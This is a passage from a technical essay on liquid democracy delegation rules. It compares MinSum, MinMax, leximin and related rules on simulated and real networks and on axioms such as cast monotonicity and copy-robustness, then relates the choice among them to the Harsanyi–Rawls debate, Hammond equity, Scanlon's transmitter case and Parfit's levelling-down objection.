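| Slashdot | 1.02 | 1.05 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Twitter | 1.00 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Artificial, nearest neighbors | 1.45 | 1.78 | 5.48 | 4.87 |
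| Bitcoin Alpha | 1.07 | 1.19 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Bitcoin OTC | 1.08 | 1.21 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

In the artificial friendship networks, which have 1,000 voters, every hundred people who delegate lose a total of about 8 places under BordaBranching and 21 under Leximax. The loss under Leximax is more than two and a half times as large, but the average ranks differ by only 12 percent. The worst-off voter gains about 0.4 of a place under Leximax. These figures are averages over repeated runs.

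Fairness doesn't require all of the extra 13 places, since some of them are the kind of waste that Leximax produces for Ana and Ben. The repaired MinMax, which runs MinSum on shortened ballots, would reach the same largest rank with an average no higher than Leximax's and perhaps much lower. On Facebook, Slashdot and Twitter, BordaBranching already reaches the smallest possible maximum, so the repaired rule would not raise the average above BordaBranching's. Leximin might still raise it, because it also minimises the number of voters at the worst level. The results don't include that number.

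Equal maxima are probably common in large networks because, among tens of thousands of people, some small cluster is likely to include somebody who must fall to a fifth or sixth choice under any rule. That cluster sets the maximum for everyone, just as three strangers could spoil MinMax for Ana's group. The conflict is largest in the nearest-neighbor networks. Neighbors tend to rank each other highly, which creates many cycles, and only a tenth of these voters vote directly.

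BordaBranching also does well when voters compare certificates. It was popular in 93 percent of the artificial friendship networks, and its unpopularity margin averaged 0.1 percent of the voters, compared with 10 percent for Leximax. This fits the earlier result about short ballots, since an average rank of 1.08 means very few voters are below their second choice.

The low ranks come with long delegation paths and concentrated voting power, which neither the total rank nor the maximum rank measures. BordaBranching counts only the rank of the delegation each voter uses, so it does not penalize a long chain of first choices. In the artificial friendship networks, a vote passes through 4.5 delegations on average under BordaBranching and 3.0 under Leximax, and the longest paths average 19 and 13. The most powerful direct voter holds 8 percent of the votes under BordaBranching and 5 percent under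 Leximax. On Bitcoin Alpha the figures are 24 and 12 percent, and on Twitter they are 29 and 26 percent.

Breadth-first delegation, which takes the shortest route, does the opposite. In the artificial friendship networks, its paths average 1.4 delegations and nobody holds more than about 2 percent of the votes, but the average rank is 2.22 and the largest is 10. Brill and colleagues see an attractive balance in "MinSum", a rule that gives each voter the path with the lowest sum of ranks. Its paths average 1.9 delegations, with an average rank of 1.46.

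The order of the rules stayed much the same when the number of voters, the share voting directly and the length of the ballots varied. This is reassuring, but the ballots are still guesses. In the Facebook runs voters rank all their friends, about 26 on average, and few people would fill in a list that long. A ballot with three names would rule out some of the fifth and sixth choices behind the largest ranks, and leave more voters with no delegate. The Bitcoin networks may be the most informative because their users did rate each other, although they rated trust in completing a trade, which is different from trusting someone with a vote. In those networks, BordaBranching's largest rank is within 0.2 of the best possible.

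## Ties and the incentive to vote directly

The earlier comparison treated each rule as if it returned a single certificate, but MinSum and MinMax often return several. This hardly matters in the four-voter example, where both MinSum certificates give four votes for yes and all three MinMax certificates give four for no. But suppose that Dee, who listed Ana first and her own vote for no second, votes no directly. Ana, Ben and Cal still have to move down at least two places between them. As before, Ana or Ben can drop to a third choice. Alternatively, Cal can copy Dee while Ana or Ben copies Cal, which now moves them down only two places in total because Dee is already at level 1.

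| MinSum certificate | Votes for yes | Votes for no |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1,1,1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1,3,1,1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1,2,2,1) | 0 | 4 |
| (2,1,2,1) | 0 | 4 |

All four have a sum of 6, so whoever breaks the tie decides the vote.

Ties are common because levels are small whole numbers, and different sets of moves often add up to the same total. The number of tied certificates also multiplies across separate groups of voters. For example, if there are ten separate pairs, the two voters in each pair delegate to each other, and each has a backup vote second, then either member of each pair can move down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 MinSum certificates. MinMax also accepts certificates in which both members of a pair move, so it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and more if anyone outside the pairs has a second choice.

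Brill and colleagues break ties with a priority order, which is a fixed list of the voters. Among the tied certificates, the rule picks the one that is best for the first voter, uses the second voter to break any remaining tie, and so on. With the order Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, it selects (1,2,2,1), and "no" wins. With Ana, Cal, Ben, Dee, it selects (1,3,1,1), and "yes" wins. An organiser who can choose the order after seeing the ballots can therefore choose the result by swapping Ben and Cal.

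### What a tie-breaker can achieve

Tyrovolas and colleagues prove that when ballots name single delegates, there is an optimal certificate under either rule in which yes gets every vote that it gets in any optimal certificate. A fast algorithm finds this certificate, so a tie-breaker who favours yes never has to give up some voters' votes to win others'.

In the proof for MinMax, the tie-breaker deletes all entries beyond the smallest achievable maximum. A voter can then vote yes only if the remaining entries lead from that voter to a direct yes vote. The tie-breaker searches backward from the direct yes votes, assigns every voter who can reach one to yes, and assigns the rest to no. The yes voters depend only on one another, so assigning one voter to yes never prevents assigning another.

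MinSum needs more care, because a certificate's sum may be too large even if it uses only entries that seem to add little. D. R. Fulkerson's 1974 algorithm marks some ballot entries as tight and sorts voters into nested groups. A certificate has the smallest sum exactly when it uses only tight entries and leaves each group exactly once. Tight entries connect all members of a group to each other, so either all of them can reach a vote for yes or none can. The backward search then works group by group. After Dee's switch, Ana, Ben and Cal form such a group. The group can exit to yes through Ana's or Ben's own vote and to no through Cal, so a tie-breaker can send all three either way.

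This is a danger if the person running the count has a favourite. But the same result also lets an auditor check the outcome by computing only two certificates, the one most favourable to yes and the one most favourable to no, because these bound all the others. If both produce the same winner under majority rule, no way of breaking the tie could have changed the decision.

Tyrovolas and co-authors also suggest that when a vote is about changing the status quo, the organisers could announce beforehand whether ties will favour the change or the status quo. This treats all voters equally but favours one option. Such a bias is stronger than a chair's casting vote, which only breaks an equal count. After Dee's switch, it determines whether yes wins three to one or no wins four to none. It cannot break ties between outcomes with the same votes. On the original ballots, (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1)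 differ only in whether Ana or Ben bears the loss, so something else has to decide between them.

### Cast monotonicity

Dee's switch made it possible for no to win under MinSum, where previously only yes could. Tyrovolas and co-authors require something weaker, that such a switch should never do harm. A rule is cast-monotonic if, whenever a voter replaces their ballot with a direct vote for an option, that option remains a possible winner if it was one before, and the other option doesn't become one if it wasn't. This must hold for every way of counting the final votes in which extra support never hurts an option. (It doesn't cover other changes, such as adding or dropping delegates.)

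When ballots contain only single delegates and direct votes, MinSum and leximin are cast-monotonic, with or without a declared bias. MinMax is not, as a counterexample with five voters shows.

| Voter | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hal | Ivy | own vote: yes |
| Ivy | Hal | own vote: yes |
| Jo | own vote: no | |
| Kit | Jo | own vote: yes |
| Lou | Jo | own vote: yes |

Hal and Ivy delegate to each other, so at least one of them has to move down to level 2, which makes 2 the smallest possible maximum. No ballot goes beyond level 2, so MinMax accepts all twelve consistent certificates. Hal and Ivy vote yes in all of them. Kit and Lou can each copy Jo or vote yes themselves, and yes wins in the nine certificates where Kit or Lou or both vote yes.

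Now Hal votes "yes" directly. Everybody can have their first choice, so MinMax accepts only the certificate that gives it to them. Kit and Lou copy Jo, and "no" wins three to two. Hal's vote hasn't changed, but casting it directly has turned a likely win for "yes" into a certain defeat.

The same ballots show how much power a tie-breaker has under MinMax. With 98 voters like Kit and Lou instead of two, the count before Hal's switch can range from 100–1 for yes to 99–2 for no. MinSum allows only the 99–2 result, because it never moves these voters to a lower choice on their ballots unnecessarily.

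The repaired version of MinMax, which runs MinSum on the shortened ballots, also never moves Kit or Lou down needlessly, but voting directly can still hurt the voter's own side. Suppose the original four voters are joined by the three strangers, Eve, Fay and Gus, whose backup votes are all for yes. One stranger needs a third choice, which raises the limit to 3 for everybody, so Ana's group votes yes and yes wins seven to none. If Eve instead votes yes directly, Fay and Gus can each reach her with a first or second choice. The limit falls to 2, Ana's group switches to no, and yes loses four to three.

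MinSum avoids this because a switch affects only the voters whose delegations can lead to the person switching. Fulkerson's algorithm can begin with all the steps that don't depend on that person's ballot, which mark the same entries as tight before and after the switch. Any further entries that were tight before the switch belong to voters who can already reach the person switching. A voter who could reach a yes through one of these entries can still reach a yes after the switch, because they can reach the new direct vote. Nobody gains a path to no, because any path through the person switching now ends in yes. The proof works for any strictly increasing weights, so it covers leximin too.

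Colley and colleagues had studied a similar property, cast-participation, under which a voter who wants an option to win can't do better than to vote for it directly. Their two greedy procedures that make no random choices have this property when ballots name single delegates and end in abstention, so the incentive to vote directly doesn't depend on optimising over the whole certificate.

### When an entry depends on two people

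MinSum loses cast monotonicity as soon as ballots may contain ORs or ANDs. Tyrovolas and colleagues prove this with seven voters.

| Voter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D | own vote: yes |
| B | Z | own vote: yes | |
| C | yes if A or B votes yes | D | own vote: yes |
| D | yes if A or B votes yes | C | own vote: yes |
| E | B | own vote: yes | |
| F | B | own vote: yes | |
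| Z | own vote: no | | |

If B copies Z and votes no, then C and D depend on A, who depends on C, and breaking this cycle requires moving voters down at least two places in total. Moving B down only one place, so that B votes yes, avoids the cycle. B's vote then makes C and D vote yes, A copies C, and E and F copy B, so yes wins by six to one.

If A votes yes directly, that settles C's and D's votes without B's help. B can go back to copying Z, and E and F follow. Everybody gets their first choice, and yes loses four to three.

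When ballots name single delegates, only a member of a cycle can break it. An OR also lets an outsider like B break it, so the rule may move B down to help A, C and D. When A makes this unnecessary, B moves back up, and E and F move up too. The same happens with an AND if yes and no are exchanged. Leximin fails on the same ballots, and Tyrovolas and co-authors show that MinSum and leximin both fail whenever ballots may contain any monotonic function beyond a single delegate. Richer ballots therefore make MinSum harder to compute and remove one of the main arguments for it.

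### Receiving votes and copying a delegate

Two other properties concern the people who cast votes for others. One is guru-participation, which requires that a direct voter (a "guru") is never worse off for receiving a delegated vote. In the version used by Brill and colleagues, if a voter represented by Jo had stayed out of the election, every other direct voter's share of the total weight would have been the same or larger.

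The second, copy-robustness, came from two of LiquidFeedback's developers, Jan Behrens and Björn Swierczek. Suppose Hal delegates to Ivy, who votes directly. They could instead agree outside the system that Hal will also vote directly and copy Ivy's vote. A rule is copy-robust if this change leaves their combined weight the same.

Breadth-first delegation shows how a rule can fail. Max ranks Hal first and Jo, who votes directly, second. While Hal delegates to Ivy, the shortest route for Max's vote is straight to Jo, so Hal and Ivy have two votes between them. If Hal votes directly, Max's vote can reach him in one step, so Hal and Ivy have three.

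Brill and co-authors prove that MinSum satisfies copy-robustness and guru-participation when a priority order breaks ties. For copy-robustness, suppose Hal copies Ivy in the certificate that MinSum selects, and then votes directly. Everyone else can keep their entries. Any better arrangement of those entries, with Hal's delegation to Ivy added, would also have been better before the switch, so MinSum would already have selected it. The other entries therefore stay the same, and any votes that used to pass through Hal to Ivy stop at Hal. The proof for guru-participation is similar. If Hal drops out, the voters whom Ivy doesn't represent can keep their entries, because none of their paths ran through Hal. Both proofs rely only on comparing sums, so they also work for leximin.

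MinMax can fail both, as a variant of the five-voter example shows. In it, Hal's second choice is Jo, Ivy names only Hal and has no backup vote, four people have Kit's ballot, and the organisers have declared a bias for yes. Hal has to use his second choice, so the limit is 2. Jo casts three votes for no, including Hal's and Ivy's, but the bias makes the other four use their own votes, and yes wins by four to three. If Hal stayed out of the election, Ivy's vote would be lost too, but the limit would be 1. The four would then copy Jo, and no would win by five to none, so Jo is worse off for receiving Hal's vote. If Hal instead votes no himself, imitating Jo, the limit is again 1. Ivy copies Hal, the four copy Jo, and the combined weight of Hal and Jo rises from three votes to seven.

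| Rule | Guru-participation | Copy-robustness |
|---|---|---|
| MinSum or leximin, with a priority order | yes | yes |
| MinMax, with a declared bias | no | no |
| Breadth-first | yes | no |
| Leximax | yes | no |
| Depth-first | no | yes |

Colley and colleagues found that their greedy procedures fail guru-participation too. In their example, a yes voter receives a delegated vote and the result is a three-three tie. If the delegating voter had abstained, two others would have copied the abstention, and yes would have won two to one. Brill and co-authors blame this on letting people copy an abstention, which their own model doesn't allow.

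### Treating voters alike

A priority order gives MinSum these properties by favouring whoever comes first on the list. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin prove that some such favouritism is unavoidable, because a rule that must give each voter one entry and one representative can't both treat everybody alike and be copy-robust.

The proof starts with two voters, Hal and Ivy, who rank each other first. Hal ranks Jo second and Ivy ranks Kit second, and Jo and Kit vote directly. Jo and Kit are in identical positions, and sending both votes to one of them would favour that one over the other, so Hal's vote must go to Jo and Ivy's to Kit. If Ivy then votes directly, copy-robustness requires that she and Kit still have two votes between them. Hal's vote therefore has to stay with Jo, even though Hal prefers Ivy.

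In another election, Hal ranks Ivy first and Jo second, Jo ranks Kit first and Hal second, and Ivy and Kit vote directly. Equal treatment requires Hal's vote to go to Ivy and Jo's to go to Kit. If Jo then votes directly, copy-robustness requires Hal's vote to stay with Ivy. But Hal now ranks Ivy first and Jo second while everyone else votes directly, as at the end of the first election. Hal's vote went to Jo there, so no rule can satisfy both equal treatment and copy-robustness.

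In the first step of this proof, equal treatment also conflicts with Pareto optimality. It gives both Hal and Ivy their second choice, but either of them could have had their first choice without making the other worse off, so this certificate is dominated. Even without copy-robustness, then, a rule that always selects a single Pareto optimal certificate must sometimes favour one voter over another in an identical position. A declared bias doesn't prevent this, because if Jo and Kit vote the same way, the bias gives no reason to choose between Hal and Ivy.

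Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin's rule averages over the MinSum certificates, splitting votes so that it favours nobody. Half of Hal's vote and half of Ivy's go to Jo, and the other halves go to Kit. They prove that the rule treats everybody alike and satisfies guru-participation and a version of copy-robustness adapted to split votes. After Dee's switch in the four-voter example, the rule would give 1.5 votes to yes and 2.5 to no, and nobody would have to break a tie.

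The adapted version of copy-robustness protects less than the original, however, because it requires only that the combined weight of a voter and all their representatives stay the same. Suppose Jo votes yes and Kit votes no, and the result is a two-two tie. If Ivy instead votes no directly, Hal's whole vote goes to Ivy and no wins by three to one. Ivy and Kit together have gained a vote, but the adapted condition still holds, because Ivy's representatives were Jo and Kit, and the three of them had all four votes before and after. Another practical drawback is that the proven bound on the running time grows faster than the seventh power of the number of voters.

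None of these properties helps much in choosing between minimising the total and protecting the worst-off. MinSum and leximin have them because both minimise a sum, and MinMax lacks them because it depends on a maximum. This is a reason to use leximin instead of MinMax to protect the worst-off. Leximin also has a small advantage over MinSum because it ties only certificates with the same sorted levels. After Dee's switch, leximin leaves only (1,2,2,1) and (2,1,2,1) tied, and both give four votes for no. Under MinSum, the tie-breaker must choose between one person losing two places and two people losing one each.

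## The arguments for the total and for the worst-off

MinSum and leximin behave alike when people cast or copy votes, because both minimise a sum. Choosing between them is a moral decision about whether it is worse for Ana to lose two places or for Ben, Cal and Dee to lose one each. Economists and philosophers have argued about the general question since the 1950s, mostly in relation to incomes and whole lives. The economist John Harsanyi argued for judging outcomes by the total, and Rawls by how the worst-off fare. Both asked what someone would choose without knowing which person they would be.

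### An equal chance of being anyone

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) gives the example of a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. This is only a personal preference. His choice would be a moral judgement if he made it as though he had the same chance of taking anybody's place. Harsanyi first used this idea in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). The argument has three premises.

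1. One arrangement is better than another if a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer it while having an equal chance of being each person in it.
2. An observer who takes someone's place also takes on that person's tastes, and so ranks the possibilities as that person would.
3. The observer maximises expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results.

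With n people, each place has a probability of 1/n, so the observer ranks arrangements by average utility. When the number of people is fixed, this gives the same ranking as total utility.

If the observer might be any of our four voters, (3,1,1,1) gives a one in four chance of a third choice and otherwise a first, while (1,2,2,2) gives a one in four chance of a first choice and otherwise a second. Suppose again that the penalty is 0 for a first choice, 1 for a second and t for a third. The expected penalty is then t/4 for (3,1,1,1) and 3/4 for (1,2,2,2), so the observer prefers (3,1,1,1) only if t is below 3. The argument therefore supports adding up the voters' penalties, but it doesn't support MinSum specifically, because the premises don't require t to be 2. An observer with a t of 4 would choose the leximin certificate.

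However, no observer with a fixed t could follow leximin in every electorate. In an electorate of a million, following it could mean accepting that one will almost certainly get one's second choice, to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of getting one's third.

Rawls objected that the observer has no evidence for any probabilities. He accepted that equal chances are the natural assumption for somebody in complete ignorance who has to use probabilities, but he saw no reason to use probabilities at all. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using them. If you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses, you would be foolish to refuse both, and your choice shows which result you consider at least as likely as the other. He added that equal chances can express the moral principle that everybody's interests have the same weight. This second answer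 seems better because it doesn't depend on what an ignorant person ought to believe, but it assumes much of what the observer was supposed to help prove.

Rawls also objected that utility numbers of this kind reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that they measure how much things matter to people. He argues that somebody who pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about winning the $1,000 as about losing the $5. That could explain the purchase, but the person might also just enjoy gambling. Ana's choices between lotteries would be ambiguous in the same way. If she refused even a small chance of her third choice, she might consider that choice very bad, or she might just dislike risk.

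### Adding up without an observer

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) uses an aggregation theorem to reach a similar conclusion without an imaginary observer. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states the theorem's premises in terms of what is good for people.

1. What is good for each person, when outcomes are uncertain, follows expected utility theory.
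2. What is good overall also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has a larger weighted sum of individual utilities. If swapping two people's positions never matters, the weights are equal.

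The theorem produces a sum even though none of its premises mentions addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the sum comes from with an example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same reasoning works for delegates. Suppose that Ana might drop to her third choice and Ben to his second, and compare two ways of deciding who drops by tossing a coin. In the first, both drop on heads and neither drops on tails. In the second, only Ana drops on heads and only Ben drops on tails.

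Ana has an even chance of dropping either way, and so does Ben, so by the third premise the two tosses are equally good. By the second premise, the loss from each toss is the average of the losses on heads and tails. Write W for the overall loss, and let it be zero when nobody drops. Then

½W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½W(only Ana) + ½W(only Ben),

and therefore W(both) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben). When only Ana is affected, the third premise makes the overall ranking follow hers, so W(only Ana) is her own loss multiplied by some weight.

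This proof requires comparing every combination of outcomes, including one in which nobody drops. Our voters' ballots can't produce that combination, because (1,1,1,1) contains a cycle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think such assumptions are harmless, since an ethical theory can rank situations that are only logically possible. That seems right here too, because we can ask how bad a combination of losses would be even if no ballots produce it.

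Diamond's coin toss, which gave two citizens an equal chance of one good, is an objection to the second premise. The third premise is open to doubt if fairness concerns what people end up with rather than their chances beforehand.

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it proves utilitarianism, because utility may not be the same as well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two people who can either have 5 units of well-being each or have 10 and 0. Both options total 10 units, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities is about 4.47 for the equal option and 3.16 for the unequal one. Ranking options by this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that gives priority to people who are worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

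To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, we also have to assume that people's good is neutral about risk, so that getting 5 units for certain is as good for someone as an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. They mention an indirect defence, which is that the theorem and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and neutrality stands out as the symmetrical one. Symmetry is a fairly weak reason to prefer neutrality.

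Applied to delegates, Sen's objection is that Harsanyi's premises don't determine t. The premises do exclude MinMax, because it can rank a dominated certificate as equal to the one that dominates it. They also exclude leximin if the same t must be used for electorates of every size.

### Rawls and the worst position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or what they will want from life, and unlike Harsanyi's observer they have no probabilities to work with. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only if these were good for the least advantaged. He called this second requirement the difference principle. If two societies are equally good for the worst-off, a more detailed version called leximin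 compares the second-worst-off, and so on.

Rawls supported these principles by comparing them with the maximin rule for making decisions under uncertainty, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is best. He said that the rule is usually a poor guide and makes sense only in unusual situations with three features:

- The person choosing has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
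- They care very little about gaining more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves.
- The other options could turn out in ways they could hardly accept.

He illustrated the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, to which we add the average for each decision.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | 4.3 |
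| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees $500. But someone who considered the three circumstances equally likely would make the same choice, so the example gives no reason to prefer maximin to an average. Harsanyi argues that, in general, maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximising expected utility would lead to much the same choices.

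When the two differ, he thinks maximin is absurd, because someone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. Suppose you live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, which you would have to reach by plane. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a crash, so under maximin you should stay in New York, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much better the Chicago job is.

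Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle itself. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with it. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the second patient, who is worse off, even though the first would benefit far more.

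Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that the maximin rule for making choices and the maximin standard of equity are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that don't rely on the rule. This answers the objection about the plane but not the one about the patients. He replied to the second objection, in a passage Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students.

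Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A country has to decide whether to give medical resources first to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest, and its choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether moral principles change above some number of people.

Rawls's distinction concerns what a principle regulates, not how many people it affects, so the question about numbers misses his point. He meant institutions such as the constitution and the economic system, which shape people's prospects from birth. A referendum on a new airport could have a million voters without being such an institution. Harsanyi's medical example is harder to dismiss, because a national health system may well be an institution of this kind.

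Rawls later conceded much of what he and Harsanyi had disputed. He agreed that using maximin for all decisions would be irrational, and said he had never proposed it. He also wrote that maximin reasoning, the best-known argument for the worst-off, strongly supports the equal basic liberties but only weakly supports the difference principle, which gives the worst-off priority in the distribution of income. He instead based that principle on reciprocity between citizens.

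### Is a delegate too small a matter?

None of Rawls's three conditions fits the choice of a certificate. The organisers have the ballots and can calculate how often each rule leaves someone with a third choice, so probabilities are available. Voters who are sure of a second choice may still care about getting their first. The worst outcome for Ana is that she casts her own vote, which people accept in ordinary elections.

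Rawls also considered an objection to maximin that uses a series of choices, one for each whole number n, between an option that gives either 0 or n and an option that gives either 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, maximin requires the second option, which gives up a possible gain of 1,000 to raise the minimum by a thousandth. Part of his answer was that such choices don't arise in real societies, because under just institutions the gains of the better-off tend to help the worst-off too. This answer doesn't apply to delegates, because improving the worst level can require almost everyone else to lose a place, as the election with one leader and ten followers showed.

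A permanent system of delegation for national elections might count as part of a constitution. But Rawls's principle of equal liberties would then apply before the difference principle, and both MinSum and leximin give every voter one vote.

Harsanyi's argument has no such limit, since its premises apply to any choice. But it concerns how well people's lives go overall, and a place on a ballot is a tiny part of a life. This matters for prioritarians too. Suppose that two voters each have 100 units of well-being, that losing one place on the ballot lowers well-being by 0.01 of a unit, and that utility is the square root of well-being. Losing two places then reduces utility by 2.00005 times as much as losing one. Priority to people whose lives are going badly therefore adds almost nothing to the case for sparing Ana two places. It would give more weight to the losses of voters who are poor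 or ill, who may not be the ones who get their third choices.

A better argument for protecting the worst-off voter is about how the voting system itself treats people. If it gave Ana her third choice in every election so that the others could have their first, she would have a reasonable complaint against the people who run it, however well the rest of her life was going. Similarly, a company can owe its staff a fair holiday rota even if some of them are rich. The argument is strongest when the same people lose repeatedly, and sharing the losses over several votes would address their complaint about as well as leximin would.

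### Four conditions on a ranking

Since the 1970s, social choice theorists have also approached the question without a veil of ignorance, by listing conditions that a fair ranking should satisfy and proving which rules satisfy them. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, describes the usual framework. Each option gives every person a utility, and a rule must rank the options whatever these utilities are. The ranking depends only on the lists of utilities, so if two pairs of options have the same lists, the rule must rank them the same way. With levels as the measure of how people fare, the ranking therefore doesn't depend on who ends up voting for whom or which side wins.

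Four conditions are central to the dispute. In each case, a lower level is better for the voter.

- **Anonymity.** Rearranging the levels among the voters makes no difference, so (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1) are equally good.
- **Strong Pareto.** If nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the result is better. So (1,2,2,2) is better than (2,2,2,2).
- **The Pigou–Dalton principle.** If a worse-off person gains exactly as much as a better-off person loses, and doesn't overtake them, the result is better. So (2,2,1,1) is better than (3,1,1,1), because Ana and Ben share a loss that Ana had alone.
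- **Hammond equity.** If a worse-off person gains and a better-off person loses, and the first is still worse off afterwards, the result is at least as good, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss. If one voter moves from level 10 to level 9 and another drops from level 1 to level 8, this condition approves.

The Pigou–Dalton principle is much weaker than Hammond equity because it applies only when the total stays the same. It still breaks the tie that appeared when Dee voted no directly. Under MinSum, (3,1,1,1) and (1,2,2,1) tied with a sum of 6 and gave opposite results. Anonymity makes (1,2,2,1) as good as (2,2,1,1), so the principle ranks it above (3,1,1,1), and the outcome is no. A supporter of MinSum could use the principle to settle ties without accepting a higher total.

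### The premise that separates the rules

In 1976 Peter Hammond proved that, within this framework, leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. The reasoning for our four voters uses utility levels between whole numbers, because the theorem covers every possible amount.

| Levels of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee | Why this is at least as good as the row above |
|---|---|
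| 3, 1, 1, 1 | |
| 2.6, 2, 1, 1 | Hammond equity: Ana gains 0.4, Ben loses 1, and Ana is still lower |
| 2.3, 2, 2, 1 | Hammond equity: Ana gains 0.3, Cal loses 1, and Ana is still lower |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | Strong Pareto: Ana gains and nobody loses |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | Anonymity: Ana and Dee swap levels |

The step that uses strong Pareto is a strict improvement, so (1,2,2,2) is better than (3,1,1,1). With more voters, the same method would let Ana gain a thousandth of a place at each step while another voter loses a whole place, so no number of second choices can outweigh one third choice.

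A year later Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers published a theorem whose conditions lead to ranking options by the sum of utilities. They kept anonymity and strong Pareto but replaced Hammond equity with the condition that adding a fixed amount to one person's utility under every option must not change the ranking. The ranking then depends only on what each person gains or loses between two options, not on how well off they were to begin with.

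To see how this produces MinSum, take the excesses for the same two certificates, (2,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,1).

1. By anonymity, we can rearrange the second list as (1,1,1,0).
2. Subtract 1 from the first person's excess in both lists. By the new condition, the ranking stays the same. The lists are now (1,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,0).
3. Rearrange the second list as (1,1,0,0).
4. The first list, (1,0,0,0), is better by strong Pareto, so (3,1,1,1) is better than (1,2,2,2).

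Each subtraction takes the same amount off both totals. If the totals are equal, repeating these steps reduces both lists to zeros, so they must tie under the rule. Otherwise the list with the smaller total reaches zero first and is better.

D'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin in another way. Suppose that a ranking may use only comparisons of who is better off than whom, and that people who fare the same under two options can't affect how those two are ranked. With anonymity and strong Pareto, the only possible rules are leximin and its mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off. A very mild equity condition excludes the mirror image.

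| Rule | Anonymity | Strong Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | Hammond equity | Only differences matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinSum | yes | yes | no, calls it a tie | no | yes |
| Sum of squared excesses | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| MinMax | yes | no | no, sometimes a tie | yes | no |

Both conditions that separate the two rules are hard to accept without exceptions. If only differences matter, losing one more place counts the same for Ana whether she has her first choice or her ninth. If Hammond equity holds, the size of anyone's loss never matters as long as somebody worse off gains something. A rule can violate both conditions and still satisfy the other three. The sum of squared excesses does this, and so does any weighted sum in which each further place down the ballot counts for more than the one before, provided the weights don't rise so steeply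 that the rule becomes leximin.

### Many small losses against one large one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case in which adding up people's losses seems wrong. A technician called Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. To rescue him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Most people think the station should rescue him at once, however large the audience. But a rule that adds up losses would require the station to wait if the audience were large enough, because the viewers' small disappointments would together outweigh an hour of pain for Jones.

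Harsanyi gives a case that makes giving priority to the worst-off look equally bad. A very expensive treatment could slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but paying for it would deprive many gifted people of a higher education. The difference principle requires paying for the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

These judgements are compatible, because Jones would suffer far more than any single viewer, while the disabled person would gain far less than any single student would lose. Scanlon compares the complaints of individuals one at a time, which favours Jones in the first case and the students in the second. This approach conflicts with Hammond equity when one voter drops from level 1 to level 8 so that another can move from 10 to 9, because seven places is a larger loss than one. It agrees with leximin about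 (3,1,1,1) and (1,2,2,2), because Ana's two places are a larger loss than anybody else's one.

How much this should count depends on how much it matters to get a delegate one place lower in one's ranking. Scanlon's case is persuasive because severe pain and a missed football match seem to be different kinds of loss. Getting one's third choice of delegate is much the same kind of loss as getting one's second, so it isn't obviously wrong to let ten of the smaller losses outweigh one of the larger. The case against adding up losses at all is therefore weak for delegates, although there may still be good reason to set t well above 2.

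### Levelling down

Derek Parfit raised a different problem, known as the levelling-down objection, in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* Suppose a misfortune makes the better-off people in a society as badly off as everyone else. This helps nobody, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say the change is better in at least one way. Parfit found this hard to believe.

Moving from (1,2,2,2) to (2,2,2,2) is levelling down. Ana drops from level 1 to level 2, nobody gains, and everybody is now equal. The levelling-down objection is decisive against a rule that only minimises the gap between the highest and lowest levels, because that rule would choose (2,2,2,2), the only consistent certificate in the example where all four voters are at the same level.

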